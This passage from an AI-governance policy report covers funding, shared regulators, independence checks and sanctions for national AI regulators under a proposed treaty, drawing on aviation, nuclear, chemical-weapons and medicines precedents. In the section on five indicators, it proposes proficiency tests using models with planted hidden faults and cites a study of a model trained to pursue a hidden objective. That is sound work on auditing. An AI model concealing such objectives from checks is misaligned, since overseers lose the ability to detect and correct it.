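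For AI, grants like these would pay for a contact office and a register. At the $300,000 per specialist assumed in the earlier staffing example, the average ozone grant would cover about a third of the cost of one specialist. A state that attracts a very large site needs far more, but it can also charge the site's owner a levy. A loan would suit such a state better than a grant, since the state needs the money before the levy comes in. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) describes a comparable decision to start revolving-fund projects for energy efficiency alongside the Fund's grants.

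### Sharing inspectors

Aviation safety needs rare specialists in every country with an airport, and small countries have shared them for decades. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda founded the East African Community's Civil Aviation Safety and Security Oversight Agency (CASSOA) in 2007. According to a paper published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation organisation, the three founders had 27 inspectors specialising in airworthiness between them and nine in flight operations, but only one in communications and navigation equipment, so at least two of the countries had nobody who could inspect that equipment.

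CASSOA now has eight members. According to Mweni's (2025) *Overview of the East African Civil Aviation Safety and Security Oversight Agency*, the agency's role is still advisory. It writes model rules, runs shared examination software, sends experts on missions and lends one member's inspectors to another. Common training came first, because a country more readily accepts a borrowed inspector who took the same course as its own inspectors. The agency wants to help with certification and licensing within three years, but each national authority still makes its own decisions.

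CASSOA, a regional civil aviation body, has been short of money for years. When it had five members it ran on $2.2 million a year, which its director considered too little, according to The New Times' *Shortage of funds hinders regional civil aviation body operations*. Oyuke reported in Kenya's *Standard* that consultants from the airlines' association called the members' contributions unsustainable and that the agency's directors favoured a levy. In 2025 Mweni still listed late contributions among the agency's main challenges, along with high staff turnover, disputes over sovereignty and reluctance to share safety data. An ICAO assessment in October 2024 praised CASSOA's organisation and rules but found that it needed to improve training, resources, quality control and coordination among its members.

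It is hard to tell how much CASSOA has improved safety. Mweni presents members' scores in ICAO audits as the agency's impact, but the members also had other help. In South Sudan, for instance, CASSOA worked with the African Civil Aviation Commission to set up the national system.

EASA, the European Union's shared agency, has a sounder income because it can charge wealthy customers. Its *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) forecasts €171 million from fees and charges and €45 million from the EU budget. East Africa has no aircraft industry of that size to charge. CASSOA lists Airbus, Boeing and airlines among its funding sources, although its members have to inspect those companies' products and operations. An AI treaty should forbid a shared regulator from taking money from AI developers, except through a levy set by law.

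A shared body can enforce rules inside a state only with the powers that state gives it. EASA certifies aircraft designs for the whole EU because EU law authorizes it to, and since 2018 a member state has been able to transfer its own oversight and enforcement tasks to the agency. Six small Eastern Caribbean states have gone further and regulate aviation through one authority, under legislation in each state. States can therefore share a regulator, at least where they already share other institutions. A shared AI regulator would need a similar statute in every member state. It would also need local officers who can enter a site or cut off its power, because it could not enforce a halt order from abroad if the local police ignored it.

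The other risk is that the members protect one another. CASSOA's board consists mainly of the heads of the national authorities it advises. This is reasonable for an adviser, but a member that hosts a profitable AI site should not be able to veto a decision about that site.

### Relying on a stronger regulator

Medicines regulators deal with the shortage of experts differently, through assessment by the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO assesses each regulator against more than 250 questions, covering tasks from licensing to laboratory tests, and places it on one of four levels. A level 3 regulator is stable and works well, and a level 4 regulator is advanced and keeps improving. WHO also helps each regulator plan how to fill its gaps. The regulator does most of the work, since it has to gather evidence and correct its faults before assessors return.

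Progress has been slow. WHO estimated around 2021 that fewer than three in ten of the world's medicines regulators could do everything their work required. In 2018 Tanzania became the first African country to reach level 3, and at least nine had reached it by the end of 2025.

In the meantime, weaker authorities can rely on stronger ones. Under WHO's guidance, a regulator that does this gives significant weight to a foreign assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. In early 2020, Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ghana and Zambia licensed an Ebola vaccine about 90 days after WHO approved it, without having to repeat the full review already done in Europe.

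Dependence on another country's checks can also fail badly. In 2022 WHO linked cough syrups made in India to the deaths of dozens of children in The Gambia, which had no laboratory to test them. India disputed the link and pointed out that importing countries usually test such products. This was not reliance in WHO's sense, because The Gambia had not chosen to trust a particular assessment. But India had less reason than The Gambia to worry about syrups that were not sold in India.

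Reliance would work for some AI decisions. A finished model is much the same in Accra as in London, so Ghana's authority could use British test results to decide whether to allow it, without needing its own testing laboratory. It would still need an inspector to count the chips in a building in Ghana, since no foreign regulator has looked inside.

Relying on a foreign regulator's decision need not compromise a national regulator's independence, provided the national regulator sees the reasons for the decision and can refuse to follow it. But many small states might follow the same one or two regulators. If they all relied on the American one, a President who dismissed its leaders would weaken AI supervision in dozens of other countries. Where two host states have tested a model, a relying state should read both assessments and give little weight to one from a regulator that has lost the safeguards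 on its independence.

### Legal drafting and partners

The OPCW offers the cheapest kind of help, since it provides advice and travel but leaves salaries to the states. In the year to July 2025 it reviewed legal texts for six states and went through drafts in detail with officials from Namibia and from São Tomé and Príncipe. It brought delegates from 23 African states to a conference where they used role plays to practise persuading colleagues that the law mattered. A delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, visited OPCW headquarters and left with a timetable for passing the country's bill.

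The OPCW also pairs National Authorities. Officials from India and Kenya exchanged visits, as did officials from Malaysia and Sri Lanka, and from the United States and Guatemala. Five new partnerships started that year.

The advice these programmes give works when a government wants to act but doesn't know how. It addresses the obstacles that states report, such as new ministers who have never heard of the convention. Samoa moved from partial to full legislation after the OPCW increased its work in the Pacific, but only two more states completed their laws that year, compared with ten over the previous three years.

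From its first day, an AI treaty should offer states model laws and pair their new regulators with officials from other countries. This help costs little and would let states set up the required regulators sooner. A model law against unlicensed training could be a few pages long. Pairing needs more care, because officials from a state that hosts AI developers can teach a new regulator how to inspect a data centre but may also encourage rules that suit those developers. A new regulator would therefore benefit from having partners from two countries.

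### Five states and twenty people

Five neighbouring states might each plan an AI office of four people: a head, a lawyer, a site inspector and a model tester. They could instead pool the 20 posts in one unit and keep one of its officials in each capital.

| Skill | Each separate office | Five offices together | Shared unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and liaison | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Law | 1 | 5 | 2 |
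| Site inspection | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Model testing | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Computing hardware | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Biological and chemical hazards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 20 | 20 |

Only the shared unit has anyone who can check a developer's defences against theft, tell what a rack of chips can do, or judge whether a model's answers would help somebody make a pathogen. The separate offices have one more tester in total, but each tester has no colleague to check the results.

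The shared unit is also much less vulnerable to resignations than five separate offices with one tester each. If every employee has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one of the five offices loses its only tester is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The chance that the shared unit loses all four of its testers is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. The true risk of losing all four is higher, because people often leave together, for instance after a pay freeze. The unit also has only one expert on biological and chemical hazards, who is just as likely to leave as anyone else.

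Twenty staff at $300,000 each cost five states $6 million a year, or $1.2 million per state, whether the states share one unit or each run their own. The saving from sharing comes from equipment, because a shared unit needs one secure testing laboratory instead of five.

Dividing the cost among members is harder. CASSOA is working on contributions based on national income. Under that approach, if one of the five states had 60 per cent of their combined income, it would pay $3.6 million. That would fund 12 of the 20 staff, so one late payment could close most of the unit. With equal shares of $1.2 million, a late payment would affect only four posts, but that is a lot of money for the poorest member. An international fund could cover the poorer members' shares, and a reserve worth a year's budget would keep the unit running during a dispute. Covering the 144 countries that the Multilateral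 Fund supports would take twelve such units, each serving twelve countries, and would cost $72 million a year. That is 60 per cent of the new money that ozone donors promised for each of the next three years.

The unit would still be too small to oversee a frontier developer. Four testers could review about four models a year at 40 person-weeks each, and fewer if they also had to supervise training. If a very large site opened in one of the five states, the unit would have to hire more people, at the site owner's expense, before the site began operating. Otherwise the inspectors would always be busy there and unavailable to the other four states.

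### Whether the duty should depend on assistance

Many developing countries argue that they should owe expensive treaty duties only to the extent that richer countries pay for them. The 1992 UN climate convention already links such duties to funding, and the idea is still central to climate talks. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November 2026 conference, restates the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities".

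Fairness is a good argument for making the duty conditional on donor funding. Low-capacity states did not create frontier AI and will earn little from it, yet under the treaty they would have to spend scarce money and staff on preventing its harms. The condition also gives donors a reason to pay, and without that reason they may stop. The Third World Network reports that Britain told the Green Climate Fund in 2026 that it would halve its pledge because it was cutting foreign aid.

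The same example shows the weakness of making a duty depend on aid. If Britain's budget cut had released poorer states from a ban on dangerous training, developers could have trained models there without supervision. A government that wanted to attract developers could also claim for years that it had not received enough help. Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, parties must give one another legal assistance, but each state owes its own duties whether or not help arrives. A third of the parties still have incomplete laws or none, so an unconditional duty does not produce compliance by itself.

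Two other treaties give limited relief to developing countries that lack the means to comply. Under Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, a developing country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the other parties that it cannot comply because financial help was inadequate. The parties must consider the case at their next meeting, and until then nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country. The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, lets each developing country list the customs reforms for which it needs help. A country that still lacks the capacity after extra time does not have to carry out those reforms until it has acquired that capacity.

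The Montreal version suits AI better because other parties decide whether the excuse is genuine. But neither treaty deals with a danger that could become serious within one training run. An AI treaty should therefore apply the ban on unlicensed training, which costs little to enact, to every state without exception. Registers, customs checks and inspectors cost more, so a poor state that asks for help in time and doesn't get it should have longer to provide them. During that extension it could not host a very large site, so developers would have no reason to seek out countries that donors have neglected.

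Host states should provide most of the money, in proportion to the AI computing on their territory, because they earn the most from the industry and have the most to lose if it moves somewhere without supervision. The United States and China would pay most of it and expect influence in return. A committee divided equally between contributors and recipients, like the Multilateral Fund's, would limit that influence.

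An illustrative sixth paragraph, on graded duties, shared regulators and assistance, could read:

> 6\. (a) Every Party shall comply with paragraph 1(a) and (b) and shall give its competent authority the power to demand information about AI training and computing from any person in its territory.
>
> (b) A Party that has computing sites above the registration threshold in the Annex, or a trade in AI chips above the volume stated there, shall also register those sites, their owners and their main customers, control that trade, and admit inspectors under this Agreement.
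>
> (c) A host State shall comply with paragraphs 1 to 5 in full. To determine whether a State is a host State, the Secretariat shall add together all the computing, in any State, that one developer controls or uses for the same training run.
>
> (d) The Secretariat shall decide which of these duties apply to a Party. A Party may ask the other Parties to review the decision, but shall comply with it in the meantime.
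>
> (e) Parties may share a regulator. Each shall give it by law the powers that paragraph 1 requires and shall name officers who enforce its orders without delay. No Party may veto or postpone a decision about a developer or site in its own territory.
>
> (f) Parties that share a regulator shall maintain a reserve equal to its annual budget. The regulator shall accept no money from developers or computing providers except through a levy or fee set by law.
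>
> (g) A Party that is not a host State may rely on another regulator's assessment of a model if it receives the reasons and makes its own decision. It shall not rely on another regulator to inspect sites in its territory unless that regulator has powers there.
>
> (h) Host States shall finance an assistance fund in proportion to the AI computing in their territory. A committee with equal numbers of contributing and eligible Parties shall govern it. The fund shall pay for legal drafting, training, competent authorities and shared regulators in Parties that meet the criteria in the Annex, and may lend a new host State the cost of starting its regulator.
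>
> (i) The Secretariat shall send a Party a draft law for paragraph 1(b) within 60 days of its request.
>
> (j) If an eligible Party requests assistance with subparagraph (b) within six months of joining and the fund does not provide it, the Party may ask the other Parties for more time. They shall decide at their next meeting. No extension shall permit unlicensed training above the thresholds or allow a very large computing site to begin operating without a regulator.

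## Checking independence and capacity in practice

Under paragraph 6, the treaty's secretariat decides which duties a state owes, but finding out whether the state performs them is harder. Statutes and budgets are easy to collect, but they do not show whether a regulator's leaders give way to ministers or whether its best engineers have left. Existing treaties and networks are used to check for such problems in five main ways, from asking the state itself to having outsiders grade the regulator, and even the stricter methods have missed serious failures.

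### Self-reporting

Every year the OPCW's secretariat asks the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention to describe their laws on a standard form. In 2025, 136 of the 193 parties replied, the second-highest number ever by the OPCW's count. For the other 57, the secretariat generally kept the status from earlier reports. A state whose law had lapsed could therefore keep its old entry by not replying.

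In their replies, some states described less complete laws than they had reported before, and some of these states amended their answers when the OPCW asked about the discrepancies. The OPCW attributes the discrepancies partly to poor record-keeping, which is plausible, since a government trying to mislead would be unlikely to report weaker laws than before. But wherever the later answer was correct, the earlier one had overstated the state's laws, perhaps for years. An online form introduced in 2020 has made such contradictions easier to spot.

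The OPCW can check some of this itself, because 159 parties have sent it the text of some or all of their measures, and a lawyer can compare a statute with the treaty. Comparing texts would not reveal informal pressure, such as a minister's phone call to the regulator.

Self-reporting is cheap and covers every state, so an AI treaty should still use it. It may be enough for a state whose only obligations are to set up a contact office and ban unlicensed training, if the secretariat reads the text of the ban.

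### Peer review of national reports

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments send written questions about one another's national reports, and each party then presents its own report to a group of countries in Vienna. The April 2026 meeting had seven groups, each including countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none.

Participation was patchy. Of 98 parties, 13 filed no report, 11 filed late, and 33 asked no written questions, according to the summary by the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Eleven did not attend. The missing reports are less of a danger because none of those 13 parties operates a nuclear power plant. But China, which is building more reactors than any other country, filed late, which left the other parties less time to study its report.

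The parties that took part sent 5,481 questions, about 64 for each report filed, and all but 79 were answered. A government that expects dozens of questions from foreign specialists has a reason to check its own claims first.

The results are much harder to use. The groups identified 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions, but the summary does not link them to countries. Each group adopted its report on a country by consensus, and that country belongs to the group, so it can apparently hold up a finding it dislikes. The parties also noticed that the groups judged by different standards, despite checklists meant to prevent this. The Swiss regulator, ENSI, describes lengthy and hard-fought debates before the parties agreed on the summary.

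Outside experts could contribute little because only 12 national reports were on the IAEA's public website at the time of the meeting. The IAEA posts the rest 90 days after the meeting, except those whose states object.

Half of the parties that completed a survey on the Convention on Nuclear Safety said the absence of performance measures limited its usefulness. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, conducted the survey for *Nuclear Safety* (2010) and received responses from 32 of the 64 parties for which the convention was then in force. The other parties might have thought otherwise, although GAO found that they resembled the respondents in region and number of reactors. GAO recommended that the State Department encourage other parties to adopt performance measures, and the department generally agreed. Most respondents still valued the convention, and they counted the duty to have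 a strong, independent regulator among its most useful parts.

Without common measures, a state can describe its regulator's staffing in general terms every three years, and a reader cannot tell whether staffing has improved. One measure could be each regulator's budget over several years, since the parties said in 2026 that independence needs stable funding.

### Expert missions

The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service sends senior regulators from other countries to examine a nuclear regulator on site and compare it with IAEA safety standards. These missions are "peer reviews, not inspections or audits", according to the IAEA's *Safety Experts Review U.S. Nuclear Safety Regulations* (2010), and they happen only when the host country asks.

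The host also has considerable control over what happens next. *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation* (Gavrilas, 2024), a paper for the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the procedure. The host chooses which kinds of facility the team will examine, assesses itself first, and pays for the team's travel. The visit normally lasts two weeks, however large the country's nuclear programme is. A smaller team returns later to check what the host has done about the findings.

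A team of 20 visited the United States in October 2010. Its members interviewed NRC staff, went to two power plants, watched an emergency exercise, and observed inspectors at work. Reading a national report in Vienna would have shown them none of this. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to the United States of America* (2011) found the NRC effectively independent, both in law and in practice. The team relied on the following evidence, among other things:

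- The President could remove commissioners only for cause.
- The President could not direct the commission's decisions, and Congress could override them only by passing a law.
- Senior staff kept their posts when the administration changed.
- Commissioners and staff could testify to Congress without anyone's approval.
- The NRC had enough money and people.

The finding was probably right in 2010, but events at the NRC since 2025 have made much of this evidence doubtful or untrue. The team described laws and customs that a later government could break, and nobody has to revise a mission report when that happens.

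Five experts returned in February 2014. They closed 19 of the 20 earlier suggestions and one of the two recommendations, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report* (2014). This shows that the NRC took the advice seriously. But the follow-up mainly covered progress on the first team's findings and the American response to Fukushima. The first team had recommended nothing on independence, so the second team had little reason to reopen the subject.

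At the 2023 review meeting, the other parties told the United States to decide on the scope and timing of a new mission. Gavrilas, then the NRC's executive director for operations, recommended that it cover radioactive materials, such as medical isotopes, fuel and waste, but not reactors. Experts had already reviewed the reactor programme, and its staff were busy with licence renewals and requests to increase power at a time of outside pressure for efficiency. She warned that diverting them could damage the agency's reputation.

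In November 2025 the commissioners agreed and told staff to wait three years before asking the IAEA for the mission (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Countries usually ask two or three years ahead, so the team might arrive in late 2030 or 2031. Every mission covers basic questions about the government and the regulator, whichever facilities the host selects, so this one should examine independence too. By then, about twenty years will have passed since the last full examination. The commissioners left open when a mission on reactors might follow.

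The NRC had some good reasons to delay. Other countries reported that a second mission took at least as much work as the first, and a board representing the American states that regulate radioactive materials advised against taking part. But letting hosts postpone visits allows them to avoid one during the years when their regulators are under the most pressure.

Japan is a worse case, because the team that visited in 2007 judged its nuclear regulator effectively independent four years before the Fukushima accident. Most reviewers have a reason to be lenient, since they work for regulators that expect a similar visit. Missions also rely heavily on documents and interviews that the host arranges.

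Hosts influence the publicity as well. Ministers had to agree before Britain could publish the report on its 2019 mission, which covered fifteen regulatory bodies, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019). When the NRC in the United States announced its report, its chairman said it confirmed the agency's "strong approach", and the NRC added that it would decide which actions to take. Readers cannot correct for this by counting the criticisms, because the IAEA warns that the number of findings does not measure a regulator's quality and should not be used to compare countries.

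### Scored audits

Civil aviation does compare countries. Since 1999 ICAO has audited its member states' oversight of air safety, and states agree in advance to admit the auditors. The audit covers eight "critical elements":

1. primary legislation
2. operating regulations
3. the state's safety bodies and their functions
4. qualified technical staff
5. technical guidance and tools
6. licensing and certification
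7. surveillance
8. resolution of safety problems

ICAO auditors work through several hundred fixed questions and mark each answer satisfactory or not. A state's score, overall or for one element such as technical staff, is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. ICAO publishes the results, so airlines, journalists and other governments can see where a state is weak.

In the mid-2020s the world average score was a little under 70 per cent. Qualified technical staff has usually scored lowest, at below 60 per cent, and legislation much higher. States also complete the easy steps first under chemical weapons law. Drafters of an AI treaty should expect the same pattern and have staffing reported separately.

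Besides staff numbers, auditors ask whether the state has set minimum qualifications, trains its inspectors, and can recruit and keep them. They also ask about conflicts of interest.

A high score does not guarantee that the regulator will resist a powerful firm. The United States scored around 90 per cent after its 2007 audit. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee later found that managers at the American regulator had overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request. ICAO's auditors mainly check whether a state has a system for certifying aircraft, and they can follow only a few decisions through it. An AI audit should therefore examine a sample of complete licensing files, including cases where staff and leaders disagreed.

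Scores also go out of date. ICAO has moved towards continuous monitoring, in which states submit evidence online and ICAO chooses where to send auditors based on risk. A state that auditors have not visited for years may still have a score based on staff who have since retired.

### Accreditation

GANHRI's committee grades human rights institutions A for full compliance with the Paris Principles or B for partial compliance. Its members are four institutions, one each from Africa, the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, and Europe, and it normally reviews each institution every five years. The institution under review submits its founding law, budget and annual reports, campaign groups may send their own evidence, and the committee questions the institution's leaders. About 90 institutions have an A, which lets them speak in their own right at the UN Human Rights Council.

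The committee judges conduct as well as law. In 2022 Hungary's human rights commissioner fell from A to B because the committee thought he had not dealt effectively with subjects such as refugees, minorities and the independence of judges. Thailand's commission lost its A in 2015, partly because of how the country selected its members, and regained it in 2022 after the law changed.

An AI treaty could copy the committee's power to open a special review between the regular ones when circumstances change, which would have allowed an early examination of the NRC in 2025. The treaty could also give a regulator time to produce evidence against a proposed downgrade, as the committee does. This is fair, but the year the committee normally allows is too long for a regulator that can license dangerous training in the meantime.

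Accreditation would also help states that rely on another regulator's tests. A small country cannot investigate whether the American or Chinese regulator is independent, but it can look up the regulator's accreditation grade. The weakness of the human rights model is that the accrediting committee works mostly from documents and interviews, without visiting the commissions. Nobody checks whether a commission's staff can do technical work, because human rights commissions do little of it.

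### Five indicators for an AI regulator

All the methods described so far depend heavily on what officials write or tell a visitor. A treaty can also require every regulator to collect the same figures in the same way each year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a precedent in its regular performance-based reviews of the states that regulate radioactive materials for it. Five indicators would cover most of what needs checking.

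The simplest indicator is the regulator's budget over time. Reviewers should take the money the regulator received, rather than the amount parliament approved, adjust it for inflation, and divide it by the number of licence reviews. A government can still distort this figure by giving the regulator extra tasks without extra money, so the accounts should separate AI licensing from the regulator's other work.

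The number of **decisions reversed by ministers** should be zero wherever only a court may overturn the regulator. But it may also be zero because the regulator gives way in advance, which is known as "prior compliance". Reviewers also need to know how often the regulator's leaders reject their own staff's advice to refuse a licence. Decisions that the government openly opposed are useful evidence of independence, although a regulator may have none if its government is sensible.

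Unfilled technical posts are an early sign that a regulator lacks specialists. But governments can reduce the number of vacancies by abolishing the posts or filling them with generalists, so reviewers should also compare the number of specialists with the regulator's published workload and check the specialists' qualifications.

**Staff leaving for regulated firms** can mean that the regulator pays too little, or that officials hope for jobs in return for favourable decisions. Some movement is healthy, because former officials take knowledge of the rules with them. A cluster of departures to one developer soon after it received a licence deserves investigation. Any count of departures should include indirect moves through a law firm or consultancy.

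A practical test shows most directly whether a regulator's staff can do their job. The OPCW already tests the laboratories that analyse samples for it. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that they must take part in proficiency tests to keep their status. A laboratory receives samples, has about two weeks to identify the relevant chemicals, and gets a grade. The tests are routine enough that in October 2026 the OPCW published a tentative schedule for 2027 and 2028, which appears in CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*.

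The treaty's secretariat could test a regulator's capacity by sending it eight AI models and giving it 15 working days to identify the faulty ones. Some would have a planted fault, such as a dangerous ability hidden from ordinary tests, and the regulator would not know how many. The rest would be clean, so that a regulator could not pass by reporting a fault in every model.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2025 that such a test is feasible. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which lacked that access, did not. A regulator should therefore take the test with the same access it has to real developers under paragraph 1.

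A reasonable pass mark is seven correct judgements out of eight models. A regulator that tossed a coin for each model would get at least six right about 14 per cent of the time, but at least seven only 3.5 per cent of the time. A regulator that judges each model correctly nine times in ten would still fail about 19 per cent of the time, so it should have a second attempt with new models before reviewers conclude anything. Its chance of failing both attempts is about 3.5 per cent.

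If ten testers work on it for three weeks, the test takes 30 person-weeks, or under four for each model. The earlier estimate for a single licence review was 40. The test therefore measures whether a team can find a serious fault quickly, and cannot replace an examination of full reviews. The secretariat should set the date at short notice and exclude outside contractors. Otherwise, a government could hire a strong team for three weeks a year. The secretariat must also renew the models constantly and protect them from leaks. A regulator can pass the test perfectly and still license a model it knows to be dangerous, so the result is evidence of capacity, not of independence.

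### A regulator that looks independent on paper

A hypothetical AI authority has its own staff, a budget guaranteed for three years, a legal ban on outside instructions, and a head who serves a single seven-year term. No ministry that promotes AI has any authority over it. It would score well on Gilardi's index of formal independence, and its national report would be truthful. Its indicators over three years are as follows, with money adjusted for inflation.

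| Indicator | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Licence reviews | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Budget per review | $2 million | $1.33 million | $1 million |
| Decisions reversed by ministers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff recommendations to refuse a licence | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Recommendations its leaders rejected | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Unfilled technical posts, out of 40 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
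| Technical staff who left for regulated firms | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Models judged correctly in the test, out of 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Ministers never reversed a decision, and the government kept its promise not to cut the budget. But between the first year and the third, the number of reviews rose from 10 to 20 while the number of specialists fell from 36 to 26, so each specialist had nearly three times as much work. The government had broken paragraph 5(g), which requires extra resources when applications exceed the plan. In the practical test, the authority did no better than chance.

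The most worrying change is that the leaders accepted every recommendation to refuse a licence in the first year and rejected all five in the third. The explanation could be innocent. The staff may have become too cautious, or inexperienced recruits may have written weak reports after their seniors left. Salaries at AI firms may also have risen so fast that every regulator was losing people.

Reviewers cannot tell from the indicators which explanation is right, but they can use them to decide what to investigate. They could read the five rejected recommendations, compare the leaders' reasons with the evidence, and interview the specialists who left. They could also check the record of outside contacts for calls from ministers or developers before each vote. If the leaders' reasons were weak and the calls frequent, reviewers could conclude that the authority was no longer independent in practice,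 even though the law had not changed.

A large change in any of these figures should trigger a visit, and the visitors should make the judgement and publish their reasons. The treaty should not attach an automatic verdict to any single figure, because a government that knows 20 per cent of posts may be vacant will aim for 19 per cent.

### Who should do the checking

The strongest arrangement combines permanent auditors at the secretariat with serving regulators from other countries. The auditors can ask every state the same questions, which makes the results comparable. The regulators are better at judging whether a licensing decision made technical sense. Neither group should depend on the host state for its travel costs, and the host should have no part in choosing the team or approving its findings.

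The regulator's staff need a way to speak to reviewers in private. Most evidence of pressure is in their memories, and they will not share it if their managers are present. In an authoritarian state, even a private interview may be unsafe, so reviewers would have to rely more on the practical test and on repeating the regulator's work.

This need not cost much. A visit like the one to the United States in 2010 takes 20 people two weeks, or 40 person-weeks. Visiting ten host states every two years would therefore take 200 person-weeks a year. If preparation and writing took the same amount of time again, the secretariat would need about nine full-time staff, costing $2.7 million a year at the $300,000 each assumed earlier. The test models would cost extra. For states that host no frontier developer, checking documents every few years would usually be enough.

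States will object that foreign reviewers could learn military or trade secrets. To reduce this risk, reviewers can hold security clearances and read the most sensitive files on the regulator's premises. If a government refuses even this, the reviewers should publish the refusal, because the government is asking other states to trust its regulator without evidence.

An illustrative seventh paragraph, on review, could read:

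> 7\. (a) With its report under paragraph 5(d), each host State's regulator shall send the Secretariat, in a common format:
>
> (i) the budget it requested, the budget approved, the money it received and the number of licence reviews;
>
> (ii) every decision that a minister, head of government or court reversed or suspended;
>
> (iii) every case in which its leaders did not follow a staff recommendation to refuse or limit a licence, with the leaders' reasons; and
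>
> (iv) the number of technical and senior staff who left, and how many of them joined or advised a supervised firm within 24 months.
>
> (b) The Secretariat shall publish these figures and may verify them against payroll, accounts and licensing files. If a regulator does not report, the Secretariat shall publish that fact and not carry over earlier figures.
>
> (c) At least once a year and at short notice, the Secretariat shall give each host State's regulator a set of AI models to evaluate within 15 working days. Only the regulator's permanent staff may take part. A regulator that fails shall take a second test, with new models, within 60 days.
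>
> (d) At least every two years, a review team shall visit each host State and examine whether its regulator meets paragraphs 1 to 5 in law and in practice. The Secretariat shall appoint the team from its own auditors and from the regulators of at least three other Parties, and shall pay its costs. The host State may not refuse, postpone or narrow the review.
>
> (e) The team may read any file, including the records of outside communications, and may interview current and former staff in private. No State shall penalise anyone for speaking to the team. The State may require security clearances for access to secret information.
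>
> (f) The Secretariat shall begin a special review within 30 days if it receives a notice under paragraph 4(g), if a regulator fails two successive tests, or if the annual figures suggest a serious loss of independence or capacity.
>
> (g) The team shall make a separate finding on each safeguard and each regulatory task, and shall not average them. The State under review may comment within 30 days but shall take no part in adopting the findings. The Secretariat shall publish the findings and the comments within 90 days of the visit, except information that the law protects as secret.
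>
> (h) A Party that is not a host State shall report every two years on its performance of paragraph 6 and include the text of its laws. The Secretariat may visit that Party if the report is missing or appears wrong.

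## What follows when a state fails the duty

A published finding that a state's regulator is missing, captured or underfunded leaves two problems. Developers in that state may be training models with nobody reliable to check them, and the other parties still have to persuade or help the government to repair the regulator. Most responses available under a treaty address only one of these.

### The range of responses

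| Response | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published finding | Other governments, investors and voters learn of the failure | A government can ignore it |
| Dated action plan | The state commits to steps that outsiders can check | The state can miss the dates |
| Conditional aid | The state gets money only if it makes progress | Rich states do not need the money, and poor ones may fall further behind |
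| Loss of treaty privileges | The state loses votes, committee seats or other parties' trust in its tests | The loss may be mostly symbolic |
| Trade limits | The state's firms lose customers or chips | The states that impose the limits also pay for them |
| Temporary outside supervision | Foreign inspectors approve training in place of the regulator | The state has to let them in |

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. The suspension had little visible effect on the government. Outside supervision has more effect, but states usually accept it only when they cannot refuse. Liberia, which depended on aid after its civil war, agreed in 2005 to have foreign experts countersign payments by several ministries and state companies. A country with a frontier AI developer would find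 it much easier to refuse.

### Aviation ratings

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses access to the American market to pressure foreign regulators. When a foreign airline applies for a permit to fly to the United States, the Department of Transportation asks the FAA to evaluate the authority that supervises the airline at home. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* rates the country's oversight, not the airline. Category 1 means the oversight meets ICAO standards, and Category 2 means it does not.

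A policy statement in the Federal Register (2022) sets out the steps for a country that already has a Category 1 rating:

1. At least once a year, the FAA looks for the countries with the highest risk, using evidence such as ICAO audits, complaints and inspections of aircraft.
2. It can warn the foreign authority informally and ask for talks.
3. If the concerns remain, it gives formal notice of a reassessment. The country's airlines may then keep their existing American services but not add any, and the FAA stops accepting certificates from the authority under bilateral safety agreements.
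4. After the assessment, the authority can show what it has corrected before the FAA decides on the rating.
5. A country that drops to Category 2 receives a corrective action plan and agrees on dates with the FAA. It can ask for another assessment when it is ready.

The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lists missing laws, too few resources and a lack of qualified staff among the grounds for Category 2. A country's airlines can therefore be denied new routes because its regulator is underfunded. Political pressure on the regulator is not a listed ground.

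After an assessment in October 2018, Costa Rica lost the Category 1 rating it had held since 1996. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rican airlines could continue their existing services to the United States but not start new ones. Mexico dropped to Category 2 in May 2021 and regained Category 1 in September 2023. Thailand dropped in December 2015, just after its last airline serving the United States had stopped flying there, and took more than nine years to recover. Three cases are too few to prove much, but the difference between Mexico and Thailand is what one would expect if the rating works mainly on states whose airlines fly to the United States.

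The FAA's early assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities it examined. By 2022, 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1, and the FAA cites this as evidence that the programme works. The two figures are not directly comparable. The FAA removes countries from the list when they have no flights or other significant dealings with it, so some of the worst performers may have left the list without improving.

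Two details are worth copying in an AI treaty. The freeze starts before the final rating, so a government cannot delay it by prolonging the argument. Airlines from a Category 2 country may still start new services if they hire aircraft and crew from an adequately supervised airline. The treaty could similarly let a developer train a model if a reliable body supervises the run.

Freezing AI activity at its current level would not be enough, because a model may become more dangerous as its training continues. Inspectors would also have to examine training runs already under way, which lack the safety record of an airline's existing flights.

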